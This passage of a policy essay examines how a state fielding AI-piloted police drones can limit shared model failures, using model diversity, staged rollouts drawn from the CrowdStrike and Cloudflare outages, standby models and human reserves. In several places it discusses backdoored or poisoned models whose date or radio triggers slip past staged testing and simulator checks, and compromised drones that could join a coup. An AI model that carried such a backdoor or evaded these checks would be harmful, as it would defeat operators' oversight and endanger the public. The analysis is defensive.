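where *c*ₒ is how often two models agree and *c*ₑ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. It is zero for models that are no more alike than their accuracy implies and 1 for models that always agree with certainty. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The average *κ* rose with accuracy. They could not say why.

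The two papers don't fully confirm each other, because both used data from the same public leaderboard. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for code, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. Part of that result may come from their measure, since a program that fails few tests can't score a high overlap with one that fails many. So it's uncertain whether better models will be more alike in the work a fleet does.

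Later comparisons show that the correlation between models varies greatly with the task and the pair of models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. The correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the deviations of Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks had a correlation of 0.12, while a cluster of other models averaged 0.90.

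*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) covers models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and one whose weights are public. A state might therefore gain more independence by pairing a top commercial model with a quite different open one than by buying from two top companies. However, the open models in that comparison were less accurate.

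A simple formula shows how much such correlations matter. If the errors of *n* models all have correlation *ρ* with each other, averaging their answers reduces error only as much as averaging

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent models would. Small models' numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.59 in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), so thirty of them were worth about 1.65 independent models. Four models with a correlation of 0.42 would be worth about 1.8, and four with a correlation of 0.07 about 3.3.

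None of these figures is an estimate of *β* for a compromise. Shared errors matter directly when an enemy exploits a natural weakness, since a painted tarpaulin that fools one model may fool all four. A backdoor, however, has to be planted. Two models can make the same mistakes because the questions are misleading, even if no attacker could reach both, and they can make very different mistakes despite having been trained on the same poisoned documents. High error correlation is therefore a reason to investigate what two models have in common, but low correlation doesn't prove that an attacker couldn't compromise both.

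### What separately built models still share

| Shared part | How one fault could reach every group | What would separate the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers collect or buy the same poisoned items | Records of every source, and some data that only one developer uses |
| Outputs of a common parent model | Developers train on an older model's answers and copy its hidden habits | Disclosure of parent models, and checks for unusual agreement |
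| Chips | A flaw or hidden function in one design affects every model that runs on it | Chips of at least two designs |
| Cloud hosts | An intruder or outage at one company affects all the models it stores or updates | Different hosts, and copies on the drones |
| Command software | A thief with valid codes can give orders to every group | Separate codes and channels for each group |

Different company names are weak evidence that two models have separate origins. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Ron and colleagues list shared training data and overlapping model ancestry among the factors that might have made their programs alike. The models that replaced Claude at the Pentagon could also have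 shared origins, even if they come from different companies.

The state also introduces common causes of failure. It gives all four developers the same requirements, so one ambiguous sentence can mislead them all. It may test all four models with the same simulator and miss the same fault each time. If one channel serves the whole fleet, *β* for stolen command codes is close to 100 per cent, however different the models are.

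Removing these links costs money because four models need four sets of tests, repairs and approvals. A police service that buys centrally to save money will be reluctant to pay for them. The state probably can't afford to duplicate everything, so it should start with the parts an enemy could most easily reach. If the command channel is the weakest part, giving each group separate codes will do more good than adding a fifth model.

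### Rival forces and machines under one command

Rulers have long divided their human forces for a similar reason. They keep rival armed forces, such as a presidential guard or militarised police, so that none can seize power alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) summarises her research on the practice in 110 countries over fifty years. She found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that the practice can provoke resentment in the army and new coup attempts. It also makes an attempt more likely to escalate into civil war.

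Her earlier article, *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that counterbalancing is not associated with fewer coup attempts, and that the odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her book, notes that she could not rule out that rulers create new forces because they already expect a coup. The risk of an attempt rose in the year after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect.

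Like De Bruin, Powell (2014) found in *Trading coups for civil war* that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the danger of civil war. De Bruin compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that turned into a civil war.

These findings carry over to machines only in part, because counterbalancing works mainly through human motives. De Bruin's evidence, which includes sixteen case studies, suggests that rival forces stop coups chiefly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. A presidential guard, for example, expects the plotters to demote or disband it if they win. A second AI model has no career to protect, so it won't oppose a compromised one for that reason. Creating a new rival force may also lead to more coup attempts, because of wounded pride or lost budgets. That increase should be smaller in a diverse fleet, unless human officers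 see the machines as a threat to their jobs.

The counterweights in De Bruin's research are also outside the army's chain of command, while a fleet by definition has one command. If the minister orders the drones to surround the parliament, and their four models are uncompromised but obey orders that look lawful, all the drones will go. Diversity therefore protects against a compromised model but gives little protection against a disloyal commander. The models could be designed to refuse such an order, but one model designed that way would protect as well as four.

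A state could put different groups within the fleet under different authorities, for example by letting the legislature hold the codes for the drones around its own building. That would restore real counterbalancing, with human commanders who have something to lose and could resist a coup, but also the rivalry and the risk of civil war, now with armed drones on both sides. A country with a reliable chain of command would probably do better to diversify its models and keep command united, though one with good reason to fear its own interior minister may prefer to accept the risks of dividing command.

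Even under a single command, a compromised group might fight the others. In a homogeneous fleet there would be no such battle, because the attacker would control every drone. If one group fought the other three, the loyal side should normally win, but the fighting might take place over a crowded city. Two against two would be much worse. If the risks to each model are independent, there is a 1.4 per cent chance that exactly two of the four are compromised in a year, though different attackers may control them. The minister can reduce the danger if she can halt each group separately, using a switch that no other group controls.

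## Staged rollout, standby models and human reserves

Even a state with only one model can avoid giving every drone the same new fault at once by using a staged rollout, in which engineers install a new version on one group of units at a time and check the results before moving on. This is much cheaper than paying four developers for separate models. If a fault still reaches the whole fleet, the state needs to replace the suspect model with an older version, a standby model or people.

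### How a staged rollout works

Software engineers call the first small group to receive a new version the canary, after the birds miners used to detect gas. Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes the method as comparing the canary with a control, the part of the system that still runs the old version.

The engineers might first install the new version in 40 of the 4,000 drones over the capital. Over two days, they would measure how often those drones crash, miss an alert or lose contact, compared with drones running the old version in the same districts at the same hours. A comparison with the previous week would be less reliable, since a storm or a football match could explain the difference. If the new version does no worse, they would install it in 400 drones for five days, then 2,000 for a week, then the rest. If it does clearly worse at any stage, they would stop and restore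 the old version.

They should decide in advance what counts as clearly worse. Google warns that strict criteria produce false alarms and loose ones let bad versions through, and that staff may start to ignore an unreliable check. It suggests perhaps a dozen measures at most. CISA (2024), the American government's cybersecurity agency, wrote guidance on safe updates with the FBI and an Australian agency. It recommends written limits on acceptable error rates and says a rollout may need a mechanism that halts it automatically.

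A staged rollout limits the harm from a faulty version in proportion to the size of the group that receives it. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20 per cent of requests but receives only 5 per cent of traffic, so 1 per cent of all requests fail. If the engineers found after two days that the new drone version was compromised, the 40 drones running it would have produced 0.02 force-days of exposure, compared with 2 if the whole fleet had been running it.

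A small first stage can miss rare faults. If each drone flies 20 patrols a day, 40 drones fly 1,600 in two days. A fault that appears on one patrol in 100 would show up about 16 times, but one that appears on one patrol in 10,000 has a 15 per cent chance of showing up. The 400 drones in the next stage fly 40,000 patrols in five days, which gives a 98 per cent chance of the rarer fault appearing.

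### What the stages miss

As with tests in a simulator, this arithmetic doesn't apply to a backdoor, which stays hidden unless its trigger appears during the trial. If the trigger is a date, the model will pass every stage that ends before then. Engineers can look for a date trigger by setting the clock forward in a simulator, but they can't test for a radio signal that only the attacker knows.

Unlike crashes, which appear in the records at once, some faults also leave no trace there. A drone that ignores a truck produces the same report as one that saw no truck, so a person or a second model has to review some of the same footage to notice the fault.

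The comparison also fails if the control has the same fault. Google's automated system tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control and doesn't try to establish that either is healthy, according to *Canary Analysis* (2018). A compromise in training may cause both the old and new versions to ignore the truck, in which case the new one will pass.

Waze, a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of the incidents on its services, according to Chamley, who works for Google's cloud business. Google helped to build the tool that Waze uses, so both companies have an interest in a high estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it covers ordinary software faults, not faults designed to escape detection.

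### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The American security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers in 2024 with an update that it had not released in stages. Its product Falcon monitors computers for signs of attack, and CrowdStrike regularly sends it new files of attack patterns.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a version of Falcon that the company released in February. That version defined a new type of pattern with 21 inputs but supplied only 20. In the tests and the early pattern files, the 21st entry was a wildcard that accepted anything, so Falcon never looked for the missing input. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a pattern that required a particular value in the 21st entry. Falcon read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked pattern files before release also expected 21 inputs, so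 it let the file through.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) explains that the company already staged new versions of Falcon itself. They went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike didn't stage the pattern files, which it designed for a quick response to new threats. February's mistake therefore passed through a staged rollout and stayed dormant for almost five months, much as a backdoor would, until the July file triggered it. Staging the July file would almost certainly have exposed the problem, because the computers that received it soon crashed.

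CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to an estimate in Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to businesses that run critical services.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Some recovered after a restart, if they stayed online long enough to download the good version. Others kept crashing until someone removed the file by hand, sometimes after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and by 29 July about 99 per cent of its Windows installations were online again, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.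 The recovery took about 200 times as long as the withdrawal, though many customers had systems running again within hours.

A drone fleet could face a similar delay. If a bad update left 4,000 drones unable to receive another, and a technician needed 15 minutes to fix each one, the repairs would take 1,000 hours, or five days for twenty technicians working ten-hour days. The technicians would also have to check that the repair was genuine. During the CrowdStrike outage, criminals circulated a fake recovery manual that installed data-stealing software.

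### Emergency services without their computers

The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes how the outage affected American emergency services. In Phoenix and Portland, people could still call 911, but staff had to take down the details by hand. In Ohio, Middletown police told the public that 911 calls were not getting through and gave out other numbers, while Columbus officers reportedly could not look up number plates from their cars. In Canada, the Edmonton Police Service's *9-1-1 lines restored after overnight disruption* (2024) reports a significant disruption to the system that handles police and fire emergency calls.

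Several services recovered the same night. Portland's dispatch system was working again by 6 am, according to the City of Portland. The New Hampshire Division of Emergency Services and Communications (2024) switched to its backup systems and had its 911 servers fully restored by about 4 am. EMS1 (2024), a news site for ambulance crews, quotes someone in emergency dispatch: "We are working off cards right now."

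The paper cards worked because the dispatchers, patrol cars and fire engines were still available. Only the computers that connected them had failed, and people could do the computers' work more slowly for a few hours. If the minister grounds her drones, a dispatcher with paper cards may have nobody to send. The Congressional Research Service lists the disruptions but doesn't estimate how much they delayed help, so the outage is stronger evidence that there was a fallback than that the fallback was adequate.

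### Staging everything that changes behaviour

CrowdStrike now sends each new set of patterns to a canary group and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each. It also lets customers choose when and where to install the patterns. Microsoft requires the security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually (Microsoft, *The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025).

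A similar failure occurred 16 months after CrowdStrike's. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to distinguish human visitors from automated ones. Every few minutes, it sends its whole network a new file listing the features that the model should examine. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of this file. The file then exceeded the 200-feature limit of the software that read it, and the software failed (Cloudflare, 2025).

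The engineers first suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as the system produced a mixture of good and bad files. They got most traffic flowing about three hours after the first errors by restoring an older file. Diagnosis took most of that time, and once they had tested the older file, they restored most services with it in six minutes.

Cloudflare already released its software in stages, but not files like this one. A ministry could make the same mistake by testing new models for weeks and then sending every drone a new list of wanted vehicles within a minute. If an enemy added a police chief's car to that list, or a clerk formatted the list incorrectly, the whole fleet would be affected at once.

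According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, the company now rolls out most configuration changes in stages and automatically restores the old settings if performance worsens. If the software can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. For one of its services, Cloudflare updates free customers first. The minister could similarly start with the drones that patrol parks and update those around the parliament last.

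Stages do delay urgent repairs. If the engineers fix the painted-tarpaulin weakness but take 14 days to update the last 2,000 drones, the trick will keep working on that half of the fleet in the meantime. Smugglers may even learn the trick from the update, since CISA notes that attackers study security patches to find the weaknesses they fix. For an urgent update, the engineers could shorten the stages from days to hours, which would still be long enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's.

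### Staging a repair

When engineers repair a compromise in stages, the drones still waiting for the repair run a version that the engineers distrust, unlike in a staged update, where the engineers still trust the old version.

Suppose each drone has to spend 3 days in a workshop. If the technicians repair ten equal groups in turn, the peak shortfall falls from 100 per cent to 10 per cent. The total shortfall is still 3 force-days, but the repair takes 30 days. One group goes straight to the workshop, the next flies for another 3 days, the next for 6, and so on up to 27 days for the last. The exposure is

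0.1 × (0 + 3 + 6 + ... + 27) = 13.5 force-days.

If *n* equal groups each spend *G* days offline in turn, the peak shortfall is 1/*n* of the fleet, the total shortfall is *G* fleet-days, and the exposure is *G*(*n* − 1)/2 fleet-days.

| Plan | Peak shortfall | Total shortfall (force-days) | Length of repair | Exposure (force-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet at once | 100% | 3 | 3 days | 0 |
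| Two halves in turn | 50% | 3 | 6 days | 1.5 |
| Ten equal groups in turn | 10% | 3 | 30 days | 13.5 |
| Groups of 1%, 9%, 30% and 60% in turn | 60% | 3 | 12 days | about 7.5 |
| Whole fleet at once, then a two-day trial on a tenth | 100% | 4.8 | 5 days | 0 |

Whether turns are worth taking depends on the fault. As before, let *a* be the harm from a day without the fleet and *b* the harm from a day of compromised service. If the harm of a shortfall rises with its square, repairing *n* groups in turn does harm of

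*aG*/*n* + *bG*(*n* − 1)/2,

which is lowest when *n* is close to √(2*a*/*b*). If compromised drones do little harm, with *b* at 2 per cent of *a*, ten groups are best. If they misread number plates and *b* is half of *a*, two groups are best, and ten would do more than twice as much harm as repairing the whole fleet at once. If the drones might join a coup and *b* is 50 times *a*, the minister should ground them all. When she isn't sure that they are compromised, she can replace *b* with *qb*, where *q* is the probability that they are. A suspicion of only 2 per cent would then make *qb* equal to *a*, which is still too high for repairing in turns.

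These figures do not account for anything new the attacker does during the repair. He would see his drones going into workshops and might use the remaining ones while he could.

They also assume that the three days are spent on work that each drone needs separately, such as replacing chips. If engineers spend most of that time preparing one new version for the whole fleet, the drones don't need to take turns. When the fault is mild, they can all keep flying until the version is ready and land only to install it.

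In either case, the engineers should test the repair on a few drones first. In the table, the two-day trial adds 1.8 force-days to the shortfall because 90 per cent of the fleet waits on the ground. A two-hour trial would add only 0.075 force-days and show whether the repair crashes drones on take-off.

### An older version or a standby model

| Substitute | Time to switch | Main cost | What it may share with the halted model | What to practise |
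|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Seconds if it is on the drone, longer if not | Storage and upkeep | Training data and old weaknesses | Restoring it on a few drones |
| Standby model | Seconds if it is on the drone and has approval | Developing, testing and approving a second model | Training data, chips and command channel | Regular flights |
| Human reserve | Hours for people on duty, days for reservists | Pay, training and equipment | Maps, radios and call-up software | Working without the drones |

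An older version is the cheapest substitute, and users will often accept one that is somewhat worse, as many did with the older Claude models during the Fable 5 suspension. But it may contain the same fault in another form. Cloudflare customers who were still on an older version of its software on 18 November 2025 saw no error pages, but the software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also turned away real people. A drone running an older model might similarly keep flying but report every van as stolen. The engineers should therefore restore the older model on a few drones about once a month to check that it still works with current maps, cameras and radios.

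A standby model can offer more independence because a different team built it. Google describes a similar arrangement for online services, called blue/green deployment. The operator keeps two complete systems and can move traffic from one to the other without downtime, then back if something goes wrong, but this needs twice the resources. A drone could store both models and run one at a time, so the ministry wouldn't have to buy 4,000 more drones. Its main extra expense would be a second round of development, testing and approval each time its requirements changed.

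If the standby model never flies, its faults may first appear when the state needs it. The engineers could give it a copy of the live camera footage and discard its decisions, a technique that Google calls traffic teeing. This would test how well it recognises a truck but not how well it follows one, since its decisions would not control the drone. Letting it fly 5 per cent of the patrols would test both. That would also give an enemy a chance to study it, but a standby with no flying record is probably the greater risk.

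As with diverse models, whatever compromised the main model may also have compromised the standby. The minister can accept that risk if the fault only makes drones misread number plates. But if the fault could let plotters take control, she has to keep the standby grounded until the engineers have ruled out a common cause, so in the most dangerous cases switching to the standby takes as long as their investigation.

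A much simpler program might be a safer backup. After its outages, Cloudflare reviewed its critical products and decided whether each should stop or keep running with reduced functions when something failed. The minister could likewise decide in advance that traffic drones will switch to a basic autopilot and send video to human officers, while armed drones will land. The autopilot could not recognise people, but an enemy could not corrupt it by poisoning training data, because it would have none.

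### Human reserves and the loss of skill

People are the substitute least likely to share the model's faults. A poisoned data set can't make a police officer overlook a truck, but she may overlook it if the same model runs the tablet that tells her where to look. Police officers who still patrol can respond within hours. Reservists with other jobs may need days to assemble, and a state with no reserve may need weeks to form one, as Copenhagen did in 1944.

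The reserve has to be large to make much difference. If machines supply 90 per cent of a state's enforcement and the minister wants to keep the shortfall in an outage to 50 per cent, reservists must cover about 44 per cent of the machines' work. Suppose an all-human force would need 10,000 officers. She already has 1,000 and needs another 4,000 in reserve. If each reservist trains for 30 days a year and a full-time officer works 220, paying them for training costs as much as about 545 full-time posts. If reservists are only half as productive as regular officers, she needs 8,000.

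Research on pilots and doctors suggests that automation weakens some skills more than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying the amount of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

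In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI aid for finding growths in the bowel. Before the aid arrived, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without the aid was 22.4 per cent. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

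These pilots and doctors were still working every day, whereas a reservist might not have patrolled for a year. If the pattern carries over, reservists could still walk a beat and make an arrest, but would be worse at deciding where to send patrols or noticing that two burglaries were connected. Training should therefore give commanders and dispatchers as much practice as it gives patrols.

Drills are the best way to find out what a reserve can do. CISA recommends regular training and simulated incidents so that staff know how to respond before a system fails. In April 2026 Cloudflare held a drill in which more than 200 people practised using emergency routes into its systems. It had discovered that its engineers relied on its own products to reach their repair tools, so an outage could lock them out. A ministry could make a similar mistake by using the drones' command software to call up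 its reservists or control the armoury's locks.

The minister could ground every drone in one of the capital's ten districts for a day each month and let the reserve take over. This would use about 1.2 force-days a year and give her an estimate of *c*, the fraction of the machines' work that people can cover. The estimate would be too high if she sent all 4,000 reservists to one district, so she should send only 400. Unannounced drills would also make real outages harder to exploit, because plotters who saw no drones over one district would not know whether it was a drill.

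### A reserve that can refuse orders

A human reserve large enough to replace much of the fleet can also refuse to serve. If a minister orders the reservists to fire on a crowd during an outage and they go home, she has no drones to send instead. Between outages, their refusal matters less because the drones can do the work.

A ruler who automated his forces to stop depending on people will probably want a small human reserve. That would leave him with a larger enforcement gap during a rollback, and it might not protect him from a coup. Five hundred armed guards would be too few to police the capital, but they could seize the parliament while the drones were down. A larger reserve drawn from every part of society would be harder for one faction to recruit in secret, though its members would also be more likely to sympathise with a crowd.

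An elected government could reduce the danger by leaving most of the reserve unarmed. Reservists don't need rifles to answer calls, direct traffic or patrol a shopping street, and Copenhagen's watchmen managed without firearms. The state would still need some armed people to protect the parliament from plotters. It could require both the minister and the legislature to consent before anyone opens the armouries, as long as both could respond within about an hour.
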